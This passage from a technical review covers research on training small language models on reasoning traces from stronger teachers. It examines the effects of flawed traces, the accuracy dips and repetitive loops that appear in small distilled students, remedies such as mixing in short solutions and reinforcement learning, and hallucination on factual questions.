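| None (starting model) | 54.2 | 16.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| Wrong answers | 63.1 | 30.0 |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0 | 30.0 |
| 100% of digits randomized | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| All reasoning words removed | 63.0 | 33.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 23.3 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 13.3 |
| All steps replaced | 44.5 | 10.0 |

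(The paper's table gives the starting average as 56.7, but the four scores behind it average 54.2.)

Li and colleagues concluded that structure matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. The first claim holds up better than the second. When 70% of the digits are random, the right digit still appears about 37% of the time, because some digits survive and some replacements happen to be right. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. The right digit is therefore probably still the student's best guess, so the training data is noisy but not misleading. When every digit is random, the student can learn nothing about numbers from the data and fails almost completely. Content clearly matters, but a student can recover it from quite bad data.

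The small differences in the table are also unreliable because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Three of them account for most of the gap between training on correct traces and training on traces with wrong answers.

The students reproduced structural damage, which is harder to average out. A student trained on shuffled steps opened over 92% of its answers with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. A student trained on examples with two thirds of the steps deleted used 45 times as many reasoning words as the starting model and wrote nine times as much, but averaged only 53.5% accuracy. A student can therefore inherit a teacher's vocabulary and length without becoming more accurate. The way one step leads to the next seems to be what improves accuracy.

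### A weaker teacher in R1's style

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, changed the teacher instead. They analyzed 16,710 successful R1 traces and found an average of 93.5 "pivots" per trace, phrases such as "What if" or "Let me check" that signal a change of direction. They wrote a prompt describing this pattern and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model without R1's training in long reasoning, produce traces that followed it. They kept 18,242 traces with correct answers from each teacher, covering mathematics, science, code and logic, and trained three students on them.

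Two more datasets served as controls. In one, the GPT-4o traces ended in a wrong answer. The other had R1's questions and answers without traces. Each cell below gives the scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on AIME 2024.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 / 6.7 | 52.8 / 10.0 | 76.8 / 16.7 |
| R1 traces | 68.4 / 23.3 | 78.2 / 33.3 | 89.0 / 53.3 |
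| GPT-4o traces in R1's style | 64.2 / 16.7 | 77.0 / 33.3 | 83.4 / 46.7 |
| The same with false answers | 48.2 / 10.0 | 62.8 / 20.0 | 80.2 / 26.7 |
| Answers without traces | 40.6 / 6.7 | 56.2 / 13.3 | 78.8 / 20.0 |

GPT-4o scored 16.7% on AIME with the same prompt, while the largest student trained on its traces scored 46.7%. Filtering helped, since the student was trained only on the teacher's successes. But most of the improvement did not require a teacher that was good at AIME problems. Training on GPT-4o's traces added as many as 30 points, and switching to R1's traces added at most 6.6 more on either test.

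That does not show that the pivots are the cause. Lippmann and Yang did not train a student on ordinary step-by-step solutions from GPT-4o, a comparison that would have shown what the R1 style added. Li and colleagues' student did nearly as well without the reasoning words, so the style probably matters because it makes the teacher check its work and try alternatives in writing.

Wrong answers did more harm in Lippmann and Yang's experiment than in Li and colleagues'. The largest student gained 10 points on AIME instead of 30. A likely reason is that Lippmann and Yang changed only the final answer, as they point out. The correct reasoning in the trace leads to one result, but the trace ends with another, so the last step doesn't follow from the one before it. When a teacher makes its own mistake, its answer usually does follow from its reasoning.

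### Honest mistakes

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested natural mistakes of that kind on a larger scale. They had Qwen3-4B answer 3,000 math problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones, and trained four student models on each set separately. Across five math tests, the wrong traces produced 94.7% as much gain as the correct ones. Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, rose from 19.1% to 42.8% with correct traces and to 43.2% with wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 17.5% to 29.2% with correct traces and to 26.7% with wrong ones.

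The students did not simply memorize the errors. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on the training problems, and the version trained only on wrong answers got 34.6% right, up from about 13% before training.

An example from Yu and colleagues shows why wrong traces can be useful training data. The problem asks for a long product of fractions in which nearly everything cancels. The trace uses the right pattern, writes out the terms and cancels them properly, but starts counting at 2 instead of 1. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces are nearly correct like this, so their result is good evidence that small mistakes do little harm but weak evidence about traces whose reasoning is confused from the start.

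A rival explanation for why flawed traces work is that text resembling what the student would write anyway may be easier to learn from, whatever its structure. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written traces with wrong final answers could train a student better than correct solutions written by people, and that having a model paraphrase the human solutions improved them as training data. This explanation might also help explain an odd result from Li and colleagues, whose student's MATH-500 score fell from 84.8% to 70.4% after training on short worked solutions from a public dataset.

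### A new procedure or an old ability

A student that improves on wrong-answer traces may have learned a procedure, such as testing a result before committing to it. Alternatively, the training may have prompted it to use skills it already had but seldom applied, which researchers call elicitation. One way to tell these apart is to give the starting model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

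$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, a measure called pass@64. If training raises its success rate to 60%, its single-attempt accuracy jumps, but pass@64 barely moves. Training that only elicits an ability the model already had should produce this pattern, while training that adds a new ability should raise pass@k even when $k$ is large.

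In much of the evidence from small datasets, training seems to elicit abilities the model already has. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base initially got 19.1% of individual attempts right but solved 62.8% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct traces raised these figures to 42.8% and 69.6%, so accuracy more than doubled while the range of solvable problems grew modestly. They also trained Qwen3-8B-Base on traces for 444 problems, all of which it already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. It improved about as much as it did with traces for 3,000 random problems.

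Li and colleagues found that their fine-tuned students performed about as well as the starting models did when given 2 to 16 attempts and a checker to choose the best one. Llama-3.1-8B stayed below 10% on one olympiad test even with eight attempts, and fine-tuning barely helped it, as one would expect if the model had little ability for fine-tuning to bring out.

Results differ for models trained on the much larger R1 dataset. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with its starting model and concluded that distillation let the student solve problems that the starting model could not. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) also reports substantially higher pass@k after distillation.

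*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. The researchers trained a student on reasoning patterns using a method meant to add no new knowledge. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its pass@k did not improve, whereas DeepSeek's student gained on both measures. The researchers concluded that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it also teaches new knowledge. This seems plausible, given that DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, but pass@k cannot settle it. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256, so pass@k can't reliably distinguish a very rare ability from a missing one.

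Training a model from scratch avoids this problem because the model has no earlier ability to elicit. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained a model this way on examples that each contained a maze, the steps of a standard search algorithm, and the resulting path. A model trained with steps from unrelated mazes performed about as well as one trained with the correct steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports that accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct steps with steps from unrelated mazes, and suggests that a consistent pattern may matter more than the steps' meaning.

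So training on a trace may sometimes help a model without teaching it a usable procedure or eliciting one it already had. It is unclear how far this applies to large pretrained models. Li and colleagues' student got worse when the steps in its training traces came from other problems. But they had mixed steps from many traces together, while each swapped maze trace was still internally coherent.

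A correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning trace behind it is sound. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied grade-school math problems with checkable steps. Answer correctness and trace validity nearly coincided on problems like those in training but diverged on longer ones. More than half of the invalid traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic and failed only because they misused the relationships in the problem.

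### What else comes with the reasoning

A student that copies a teacher's way of working also copies it where it doesn't help. *ReJump* (2025) found that distilled models explored and verified more than their starting models, but also overthought and forgot more. This change can help on the Game of 24, a number puzzle that rewards trying many combinations, and hurt on MATH-500. Students may also fail to learn when long reasoning is worthwhile. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* tested 14 models and found a correlation of 0.64 between the teachers' reasoning effort and how hard people find a problem. Students trained by SFT copied the length of the teachers' traces but lost much of that correlation.

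On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text, seems to pass on habits even more broadly. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) separated math problems the teacher solved in all four attempts from those it solved in none. Students trained on 25,000 problems from either group reached nearly the same accuracy, so the teacher's scores were useful even on problems it couldn't solve.

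Students trained only on math prompts also moved toward their teacher's level in programming and science, even when that level was lower than their own. For example, the teacher JustRL-1.5B was worse at science than its student, and training on its outputs lowered the student's science score.

This broad transfer depended on the teacher and student coming from the same base model. Light-R1-14B was better at math than Polaris-7B, but it produced a weaker student because only Polaris-7B shared the student's base model. One experiment used both teachers, with Light-R1-14B scoring the math prompts and Polaris-7B scoring those on science and instruction-following. Giving Light-R1-14B a larger share of the prompts made the student worse at math, because the student had been learning math mostly from Polaris-7B, through the other prompts. The researchers warn that unwanted behavior could spread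 in the same way, so developers should test a student outside the subjects they trained it on.

### A coding agent and its teacher

The same question applies to agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen2.5-32B model fine-tuned on recordings of Claude's work. Both tried to fix real software bugs using SWE-agent, a program that lets a model search code, edit files and run tests. Oderinwale reduced 284 of Claude's runs and 498 of the fine-tuned model's runs to sequences of these actions.

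The student picked up the teacher's full range of actions. The divergence between their habits, which would be zero if they were identical, was 0.25, compared with about 0.52 for models of the same family from different generations. The pair of actions that most distinguished the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the other agents was creating a file and then running a test, and this was also the student's most distinctive pair.

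The student used this repertoire less evenly than the teacher. The entropy of its actions, which measures how varied they are, was 0.41 bits lower, roughly the difference between choosing equally among 100 actions and among 75. Oderinwale did not test Qwen2.5-32B before the fine-tuning, so the narrowing could come from the starting model, from fine-tuning in general or from these particular recordings.

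Oderinwale also suggests that closer imitation might help the student succeed. The student's successful runs shared 0.204 of the teacher's tool signatures, and its failed runs shared 0.193. That gap of about 0.01 is too small to support the suggestion, especially with no estimate of random variation. Even a larger gap could just mean that both models take the same steps on easy bugs.

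## Small models trained on long reasoning traces: lost accuracy and endless loops

Large student models usually get better at mathematics when they train on a stronger model's reasoning traces, but students with three billion parameters or fewer often get worse, at least at first. Their answers become several times longer and contain more mistakes, and some repeat the same sentences until they reach the length limit. At least one of the teachers almost never repeats itself this way, so copying alone can't explain the loops.

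### Accuracy falls before it recovers

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine assistant models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on correct traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for math problems. They trained separate copies of each model on 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 and 220,000 traces, and tested them on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another set of American contest problems.

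After training on 8,000 traces, models of every size had lost accuracy. Gemma-3-1B did worst, falling from 24% to about 6%, while Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. The larger models recovered quickly with more traces. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its starting accuracy after 16,000, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was slightly above its own after 32,000. The smallest models never fully recovered. After all 220,000 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, down from 14% before training, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%.

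Answers became much longer after training on 8,000 traces, then shortened as accuracy recovered. After 32,000 traces, the 14B model scored 66% with answers of about 4,000 tokens, while the 7B model scored 53% with answers of about 5,000 tokens.

Luo and colleagues also changed the batch size along with the amount of data. Each training update averages over a batch of examples, and they used batches of 8 for the smallest dataset and 128 for the largest, with the same learning rate. Every copy got roughly 3,000 to 4,000 updates, but the copies trained on the least data got the noisiest ones, which may have caused some of the damage. Lippmann and Yang trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 18,000 R1 traces, and its MATH-500 score nearly doubled. So a small model doesn't have to lose accuracy at this scale, and the training settings and starting model probably matter a good deal.

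A similar dip can appear within a single training run. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight passes over 20,480 math traces from Qwen3-32B. On several tests outside mathematics, including programming and science, the model first got worse and then rose above its starting level. Its answers tended to be longest when its accuracy was lowest. Stopping after one pass would have suggested that the training barely helped outside mathematics. But weaker models trained on the same data gained little or lost accuracy, even in mathematics, and kept writing long answers.

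### Reflection without effective checking

Luo and colleagues proposed that a student first learns the surface features of reflective reasoning, such as writing that it will double-check a step, and that this makes its answers longer, giving it more chances to make mistakes.

To test the first part, they looked for reflection in 4,000 answers to MATH-500 problems, using a list of phrases and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge. In the Qwen students, the share of answers with reflection rose from under 5% to about 75% after only 8,000 traces. In the 1.5B and 3B students, answers with reflection were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without it. The students clearly pick up reflection early, but the link with length is weaker evidence, because a hard problem could cause both more reflection and a longer answer.

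For the second part, the researchers wrote 400 arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations each. These require careful calculation but no mathematical insight. After 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on them fell by 30%, and its average answer grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. Most of the other models followed the same pattern and recovered with more data. The exceptions were the two smallest Llama models, which had scored below 20% to begin with.

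One of the expressions was (14 × 21 × 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) − 11 + 59 + 71 + 60, which equals 11,440. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved it in a few lines. After training on 8,000 traces, it correctly reached 11,250 but then wrote that adding 50 gives 11,290. It rechecked the calculation several times, made the same error each time and marked the step as correct. As a sensible check, it also tried adding the last three numbers together first, but another error gave 11,340. It then rejected the check and answered 11,430, after more than 5,000 tokens. The version trained on 64,000 traces also checked itself repeatedly, but got the right answer.

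The arithmetic test doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the training may also have made the student less accurate at each step. The worked example suggests a more specific problem than length. The student had learned to recheck its work, but this rarely helped because it made the same mistake again.

### How errors compound

Suppose a model has a chance $\varepsilon$ of making an error at each token, independently of the others, and never corrects one. The chance that a trace of $n$ tokens contains no error is

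$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\approx e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

At one error per 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token trace is error-free 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token trace about 0.005% of the time, or once in 22,000 attempts. Accumulated errors can't be the only factor, because they would make long reasoning hopeless for large models too. The traces DeepSeek used to train its students averaged over 5,000 tokens, and at that rate fewer than 1% of traces that long would be error-free. Yet R1 solves about 80% of AIME problems.

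But a good reasoning model corrects many of its errors. If it corrects a share $c$ of them, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to $\varepsilon(1-c)$. With 90% corrected, the 10,000-token trace comes out right 37% of the time, and with 99% corrected it comes out right 90% of the time. Long traces can therefore be reliable when the model's checking works, but a student that repeats an error whenever it checks has a $c$ close to zero for that error. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) list "self-correction collapse" among the ways distillation fails, and consider the gap between teacher and student the most fundamental cause.

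The formula also treats every error as equally bad, however early it happens. In practice, a model builds on what it has already written. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, separate two ways this can go wrong. They study a simple model that learns to solve linear regression problems from examples of gradient descent, a procedure that improves an estimate step by step. After training, the model applies the step it has learned over and over, more times than any training example showed. In one direction of the estimate, the error then behaves like

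$$z_{t+1}=r\,z_t+b$$

where $b$ is what each step adds and $r$ is the factor by which a step multiplies the error already there.

If $r=1$, each new error adds to the earlier ones, so the total grows in proportion to the number of steps and the squared error grows with the square of that number. If $r>1$, the model amplifies its errors, and they grow exponentially. If $r$ is below 1, each step shrinks the existing error, and the total levels off. With $b=0.01$, the error after 100 steps is 1 when $r=1$, about 26 when $r=1.05$, and about 0.2 when $r=0.95$. Self-correction in a language model has an effect similar to an $r$ below 1.

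Takanami and Pehlevan also found that when each problem comes with too few examples to determine the right rule, more training data can make long reasoning worse before making it better. With very little training data, the model hardly used its current estimate, so errors only accumulated. With somewhat more, it began to build on its estimate using the wrong rule, which amplified its errors. With more still, it learned the right rule. The researchers suggest this could explain the dip that Ren and colleagues saw. But their theory is about linear regression, which is far from competition mathematics, so it doesn't establish the cause of the dip in language models.

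### The learnability gap

If long traces are too hard for a small student, shorter solutions might work better. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared long traces with short solutions on ten students, using problems from a set of 7,500. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the long traces and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the short solutions, and the researchers kept only problems that both models solved. A second comparison used ordinary solutions from two Qwen2.5 teachers, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. The table gives each student's average score on five math tests.

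| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
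| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better when trained on short solutions, and every larger one did better when trained on long traces. Li and colleagues call this the "small model learnability gap". The teacher's size had a less consistent effect. Only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher, and for one of them the difference was less than a point.

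Parameter count may partly be a proxy for what the student already knows. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized for mathematics had a much smaller gap than the general model of the same size. Base models generally had a larger gap than assistants.

The researchers' testing method probably made long traces look worse than they are. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token. Reasoning models repeat themselves most in this setting, which is why Luo and colleagues avoided it. The dataset was also small, at 7,500 traces, a size at which the students in *Through the Valley* had lost accuracy and not yet regained it. The experiment is good evidence that short solutions are a safer choice when data is scarce, but it doesn't show that a 1.5B model can't learn from long traces.

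### Students that loop when their teachers do not

In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how distilled students fail on MATH-500. Some of these students had trained on 1,000 questions with either long traces from R1 or shorter ones from one of Google's Gemini models. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to identify wrong answers that were excessively long and repetitive. These made up over 60% of all wrong answers from the 1.5B student trained on R1's traces. The rate was lower in larger students and in students trained on the Gemini traces. One answer contained the word "wait" 577 times and repeated one paragraph 180 times, and it hit the length limit without giving a result. Because the two sets of traces came from different teachers as well as differing in length, the comparison can't show that length alone was responsible.

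*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether students get looping from their teachers by measuring it in several reasoning models on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. An answer counted as looping if it contained the same run of 30 consecutive words or tokens at least 20 times. The rates below are for a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, and at one it draws tokens according to its own probabilities.

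| Model | How it relates to the others | Answers that loop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Student of R1 | 76 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Student of R1 | 49 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Student of R1 | 37 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Student of R1 | 54 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Student of QwQ-32B | 30 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Student of QwQ-32B | 10 |
| QwQ-32B | Teacher of the OpenThinker3 models | 4 |

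The OpenThinker3 models provide the clearest answer. The 1.5B student looped more than seven times as often as its teacher, and Pipis and colleagues found the same ordering on science questions. A student that had learned its teacher's behavior perfectly would loop no more than the teacher does. In this case, distillation produced the failure, and the student did not inherit it. The ordinary assistant versions of these models loop less than the reasoning versions, so the starting models don't account for it either. (The researchers did not measure R1, so the rates for its students have no teacher to compare with.)

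Size is only part of the explanation. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B loops nine times as often as QwQ-32B, which has the same number of parameters. The two 1.5B students also differ widely, at 76% and 30%, so the training data or procedure must matter too.

The teacher does contribute the backtracking and restating that make up the loops. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that loops of repeated statements often begin when a model is stuck and writes a reflective phrase. It also found loops of repeated numbers in base models and ordinary assistants, so copied reflection can't be the only cause. But a student that has learned to reconsider without learning what to do next can easily get stuck.

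For example, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on an AIME probability problem about pairing up twelve letters, repeating how to put two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut its answer off just before the final loop and had it and its teacher continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, but none of the teacher's five did. At a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness, 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations contained a useful insight, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-5, compared with 1 of the student's 50. The problem was still solvable from that point, but the student gave very little probability to the steps that would have solved it.

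### How loops start, and what temperature fixes

Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms. One begins with a step that is hard to learn. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step with probability $1-p$ and restates something with probability $p$. The student can't tell which of $n$ plausible steps is the correct one, so the best it can do is to spread the probability evenly:

$$P(\text{each plausible step})=\frac{1-p}{n},\qquad P(\text{restating})=p$$

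With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, each of the five steps gets a probability of 0.14 and restating gets 0.30. The student still gives moving forward a total probability of 70%, as the teacher does. But restating is now the most probable single choice, so under greedy decoding the student restates, returns to the same decision and restates again.

The researchers reproduced this by training a small model from scratch on walks through a graph where only one of five branches at a junction leads to the goal. The training walks moved toward the goal 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. The model couldn't learn which branch to take. Under greedy decoding, it mostly moved back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in 5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random.

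The other mechanism can cause loops even without a hard step. When several options are equally good, a trained model will slightly prefer one by accident, and it tends to prefer the same one the next time it faces the choice. In a version of the graph where the training walks picked branches at random, the model's top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Its accuracy with greedy decoding was only 44%, because it kept returning to branches it had already tried. OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on another AIME problem. It made a mistake that led to a contradiction, started over, and then made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction several more times.

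Once a loop begins, each repetition raises the probability the model assigns to further repetition. In the graph experiments, one looping example per 1,000 in the training data was enough to produce this effect.

Raising the temperature helps with both mechanisms, but it fully solves only the second. When the model had accidental preferences, a little randomness raised its accuracy to about 99%, and its walks were as short as those it had trained on. When the right branch was hard to learn, randomness broke the loops but did not help the model choose the right branch. In a version whose training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the model at a temperature of one took 67 steps on average, against 25 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal 72% of the time. The real students seem closer to this case, since at higher temperatures the OpenThinker3 models largely stop looping but still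 write much longer answers than QwQ-32B. Adjusting the temperature is therefore sensible when using such a model, but it does not improve the student's poor choice of steps.

### How well the remedies work

The easiest change to the training data is to mix in shorter solutions. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on one long trace for every four short solutions, and it averaged 45.9 across five tests, compared with 43.4 when trained on short solutions alone and 40.3 on long traces alone. Llama-3.2-3B scored 35.1 with the mix, 33.1 with short solutions alone and 32.5 with long traces alone. The researchers chose the ratio because it worked best for the Qwen model on these same five tests, so that model's gain is probably a little inflated.

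Answers averaged 576 tokens for the student trained on short solutions, 1,249 for the mixed student and 3,385 for the student trained on long traces. At a rate of one uncorrected error per 1,000 tokens, about 56%, 29% and 3% of answers of these lengths would be free of errors. The actual scores differed far less, and the shortest answers did not score highest, so some extra length evidently helps more than it hurts, even in a 3B model.

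More training also helps, even on the same traces. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes over 2,500 traces with one pass over 20,000, using the same batch size and number of updates. Repeating the smaller set gave higher accuracy, with 61.7% against 48.0% on AIME 2024 and 59.9% against 46.8% on graduate-level science questions. Eight passes over all 20,000, with larger batches, raised accuracy to 66.0% and 63.3%. A developer with few traces should probably repeat them before paying for more. However, the student in this test had 14 billion parameters, and in *Through the Valley* even four passes over 8,000 traces left small models worse off. Too much repetition can also hurt large students. After sixteen passes with a high learning rate that never decreased, accuracy fell again and the answers grew longer.

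Reinforcement learning (RL) can restore the accuracy a small model loses in distillation, provided the model was trained on enough traces. Luo and colleagues applied RL to distilled Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, rewarding only correct final answers. Models trained on 8,000 traces stayed behind those that had seen none, while models trained on 128,000 ended up well ahead. Even the 0.5B model, which had lost accuracy in distillation, finished 13% above the baseline. A developer who plans to use RL may therefore do well to accept a temporary loss, and could make the wrong decision by judging the distilled model before RL.

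The reward also matters. Zhang and colleagues added a mild penalty for length and cut the number of tokens by about half, with little or no loss of accuracy. By contrast, in tests by Pipis and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which learned from an OpenAI model's traces, looped in 43% of its answers, and a version with a light round of RL looped in 45%. Zhang and colleagues also shortened answers by up to half without training or loss of accuracy, by raising the probability of the token that ends the answer. That token was already among the model's five most probable choices at the end of 87.5% of repeated blocks.

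On-policy distillation seems like a natural remedy because the student trains on its own text, including text that has gone wrong. It can also be efficient. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which an 8B student reached 60% on AIME 2024 after supervised training on 400,000 prompts, then 70% after about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. The lab estimated that supervised training would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%.

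Smaller students gain less from it and can fail to stop reasoning. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into three smaller Qwen3 models. The students first learned the format of long reasoning from 5,878 short solutions, then trained on-policy with a limit of 7,168 tokens per answer. The table gives accuracy on three math tests and the share of training answers in which the student ended its reasoning.

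| Student | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Reasoning ended, steps 1–5 (%) | Reasoning ended, steps 6–10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 53.2 | 65.1 | 61.7 | 21.1 |
| 1.7B | 35.8 | 39.2 | 44.5 | 12.8 |
| 0.6B | 23.8 | 29.4 | 58.3 | 11.3 |

Within ten steps, most answers ran on until they hit the length limit, and the two smaller students later almost never ended their reasoning. Accuracy still rose because the results students did state were right more often than before. The two smaller students' scores rose only slightly because they stated a result much less often. Many unfinished answers contained the right value early on, but the student kept writing.

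The cause is how the teacher scores the student's text. Where a student ended its reasoning, the teacher usually gave stopping a high probability too. But along a typical answer that ran on, the teacher never gave stopping a probability above about one in ten million, so training didn't push the student to stop. Training mainly preserved stops that came after a correct answer and removed the others. Before on-policy training, 52% of the 4B student's stops came after a correct answer, compared with only 4% of the 0.6B student's, so the smallest model had almost no stops that training would preserve. When the researchers repeated the training with models that answer without a separate reasoning phase, every student kept stopping normally, and accuracy rose by 12 points for the largest student, 15 for the middle one and 28 for the smallest.

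One possible fix is to have the teacher score brevity directly. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that the ordinary method passes on the teacher's habit of overthinking, or reasoning for longer than a problem needs. It proposes having the teacher score each of the student's tokens twice, once under a prompt that calls for little reasoning and once under a prompt that calls for a lot, and training the student on the difference. This substantially shortened reasoning on nine tests that combine images and text, without lowering performance. However, a student that overthinks does eventually stop, so this method may not be enough for one that has lost the ability to finish.

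## Hallucination in distilled and reinforcement-trained reasoning models

A reasoning model can check a calculation by redoing it, but it has no comparable way to check a remembered fact. If it never learned who founded a band, reasoning longer may only give it more names to choose from. In May 2025, two research groups tested whether reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary ones. Both found that students distilled from R1 often did badly on factual questions. They disagreed about R1 itself, which was trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

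### Three training recipes

Yao and colleagues compared released reasoning models with non-reasoning versions on TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. They grouped the models by training method: SFT on reasoning examples followed by RL, distillation alone, or RL alone. The table shows one pair from each group.

| Training | Non-reasoning model | Reasoning model | Test | Accuracy without reasoning training (%) | Accuracy with it (%) |
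|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | SimpleQA | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| Distillation alone | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | TriviaQA | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| RL alone | MiMo-7B | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | TriviaQA | 45.4 | 15.5 |

The distilled models varied more than the table shows. Their average accuracy fell, but R1's 70-billion-parameter student had mixed results and Qwen3-14B barely changed. The models trained with RL alone mostly did worst. Yao and colleagues concluded that SFT followed by RL generally reduces hallucination, while either alone tends to increase it.

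Factors other than the training recipe may explain the differences. The models trained with both SFT and RL were also larger, with at least 32 billion parameters in the examples the researchers analyze most closely, while DeepMath-Zero and MiMo, which had only RL, have 7 billion. A larger model has usually learned more facts, so it has more to recall when it thinks longer. Qwen3-14B is also an imperfect example of SFT alone, because Alibaba finished training its smaller Qwen3 models with on-policy distillation. DeepSeek built both R1 and V3 from V3-Base, so V3 is not R1's starting model. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for such differences because they could study only released models.

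A bigger problem is that the main results are accuracies, which don't separate incorrect responses from those not attempted, even though the grading instructions had a category for each. The Llama student's drop in accuracy may therefore include admissions of ignorance and responses that never reached an answer.

### Repeated flaws and mismatched answers

Yao and colleagues also looked for faults in the reasoning behind the wrong answers. They used Qwen3-32B to judge how often the model kept returning to the same mistaken idea ("flaw repetition") and how often its final answer contradicted its reasoning ("think-answer mismatch").

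| Model | Training | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA / TriviaQA (% of wrong answers) | Mismatch, SimpleQA / TriviaQA (% of wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | SFT, then RL | 5.6 / 5.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| DeepMath-Zero (7B) | RL alone | 17.8 / 14.7 | 4.6 / 4.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation alone | 9.7 / 17.9 | 1.0 / 1.7 |

In an example of flaw repetition, DeepMath-Zero generated a false quotation from the television series *House of the Dragon* and repeated it until it reached its length limit, without ever giving an answer. This resembles the loops of small distilled models more than a false statement presented as fact, but an accuracy score counts both as failures.

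In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's answer did not match its reasoning when it was asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers. Its trace settled on Freddie Keppard, with some doubt, but it answered Fred Hager. The paper lists Keppard as correct, but Jelly Roll Morton founded the band, so the reasoning was wrong too.

These faults explain only a small part of the problem, since even in the worst case more than 75% of the wrong answers showed neither fault. The non-reasoning models showed neither, but they don't write a separate trace for the answer to contradict. The comparison also mixes a 32B model with two 7B models.

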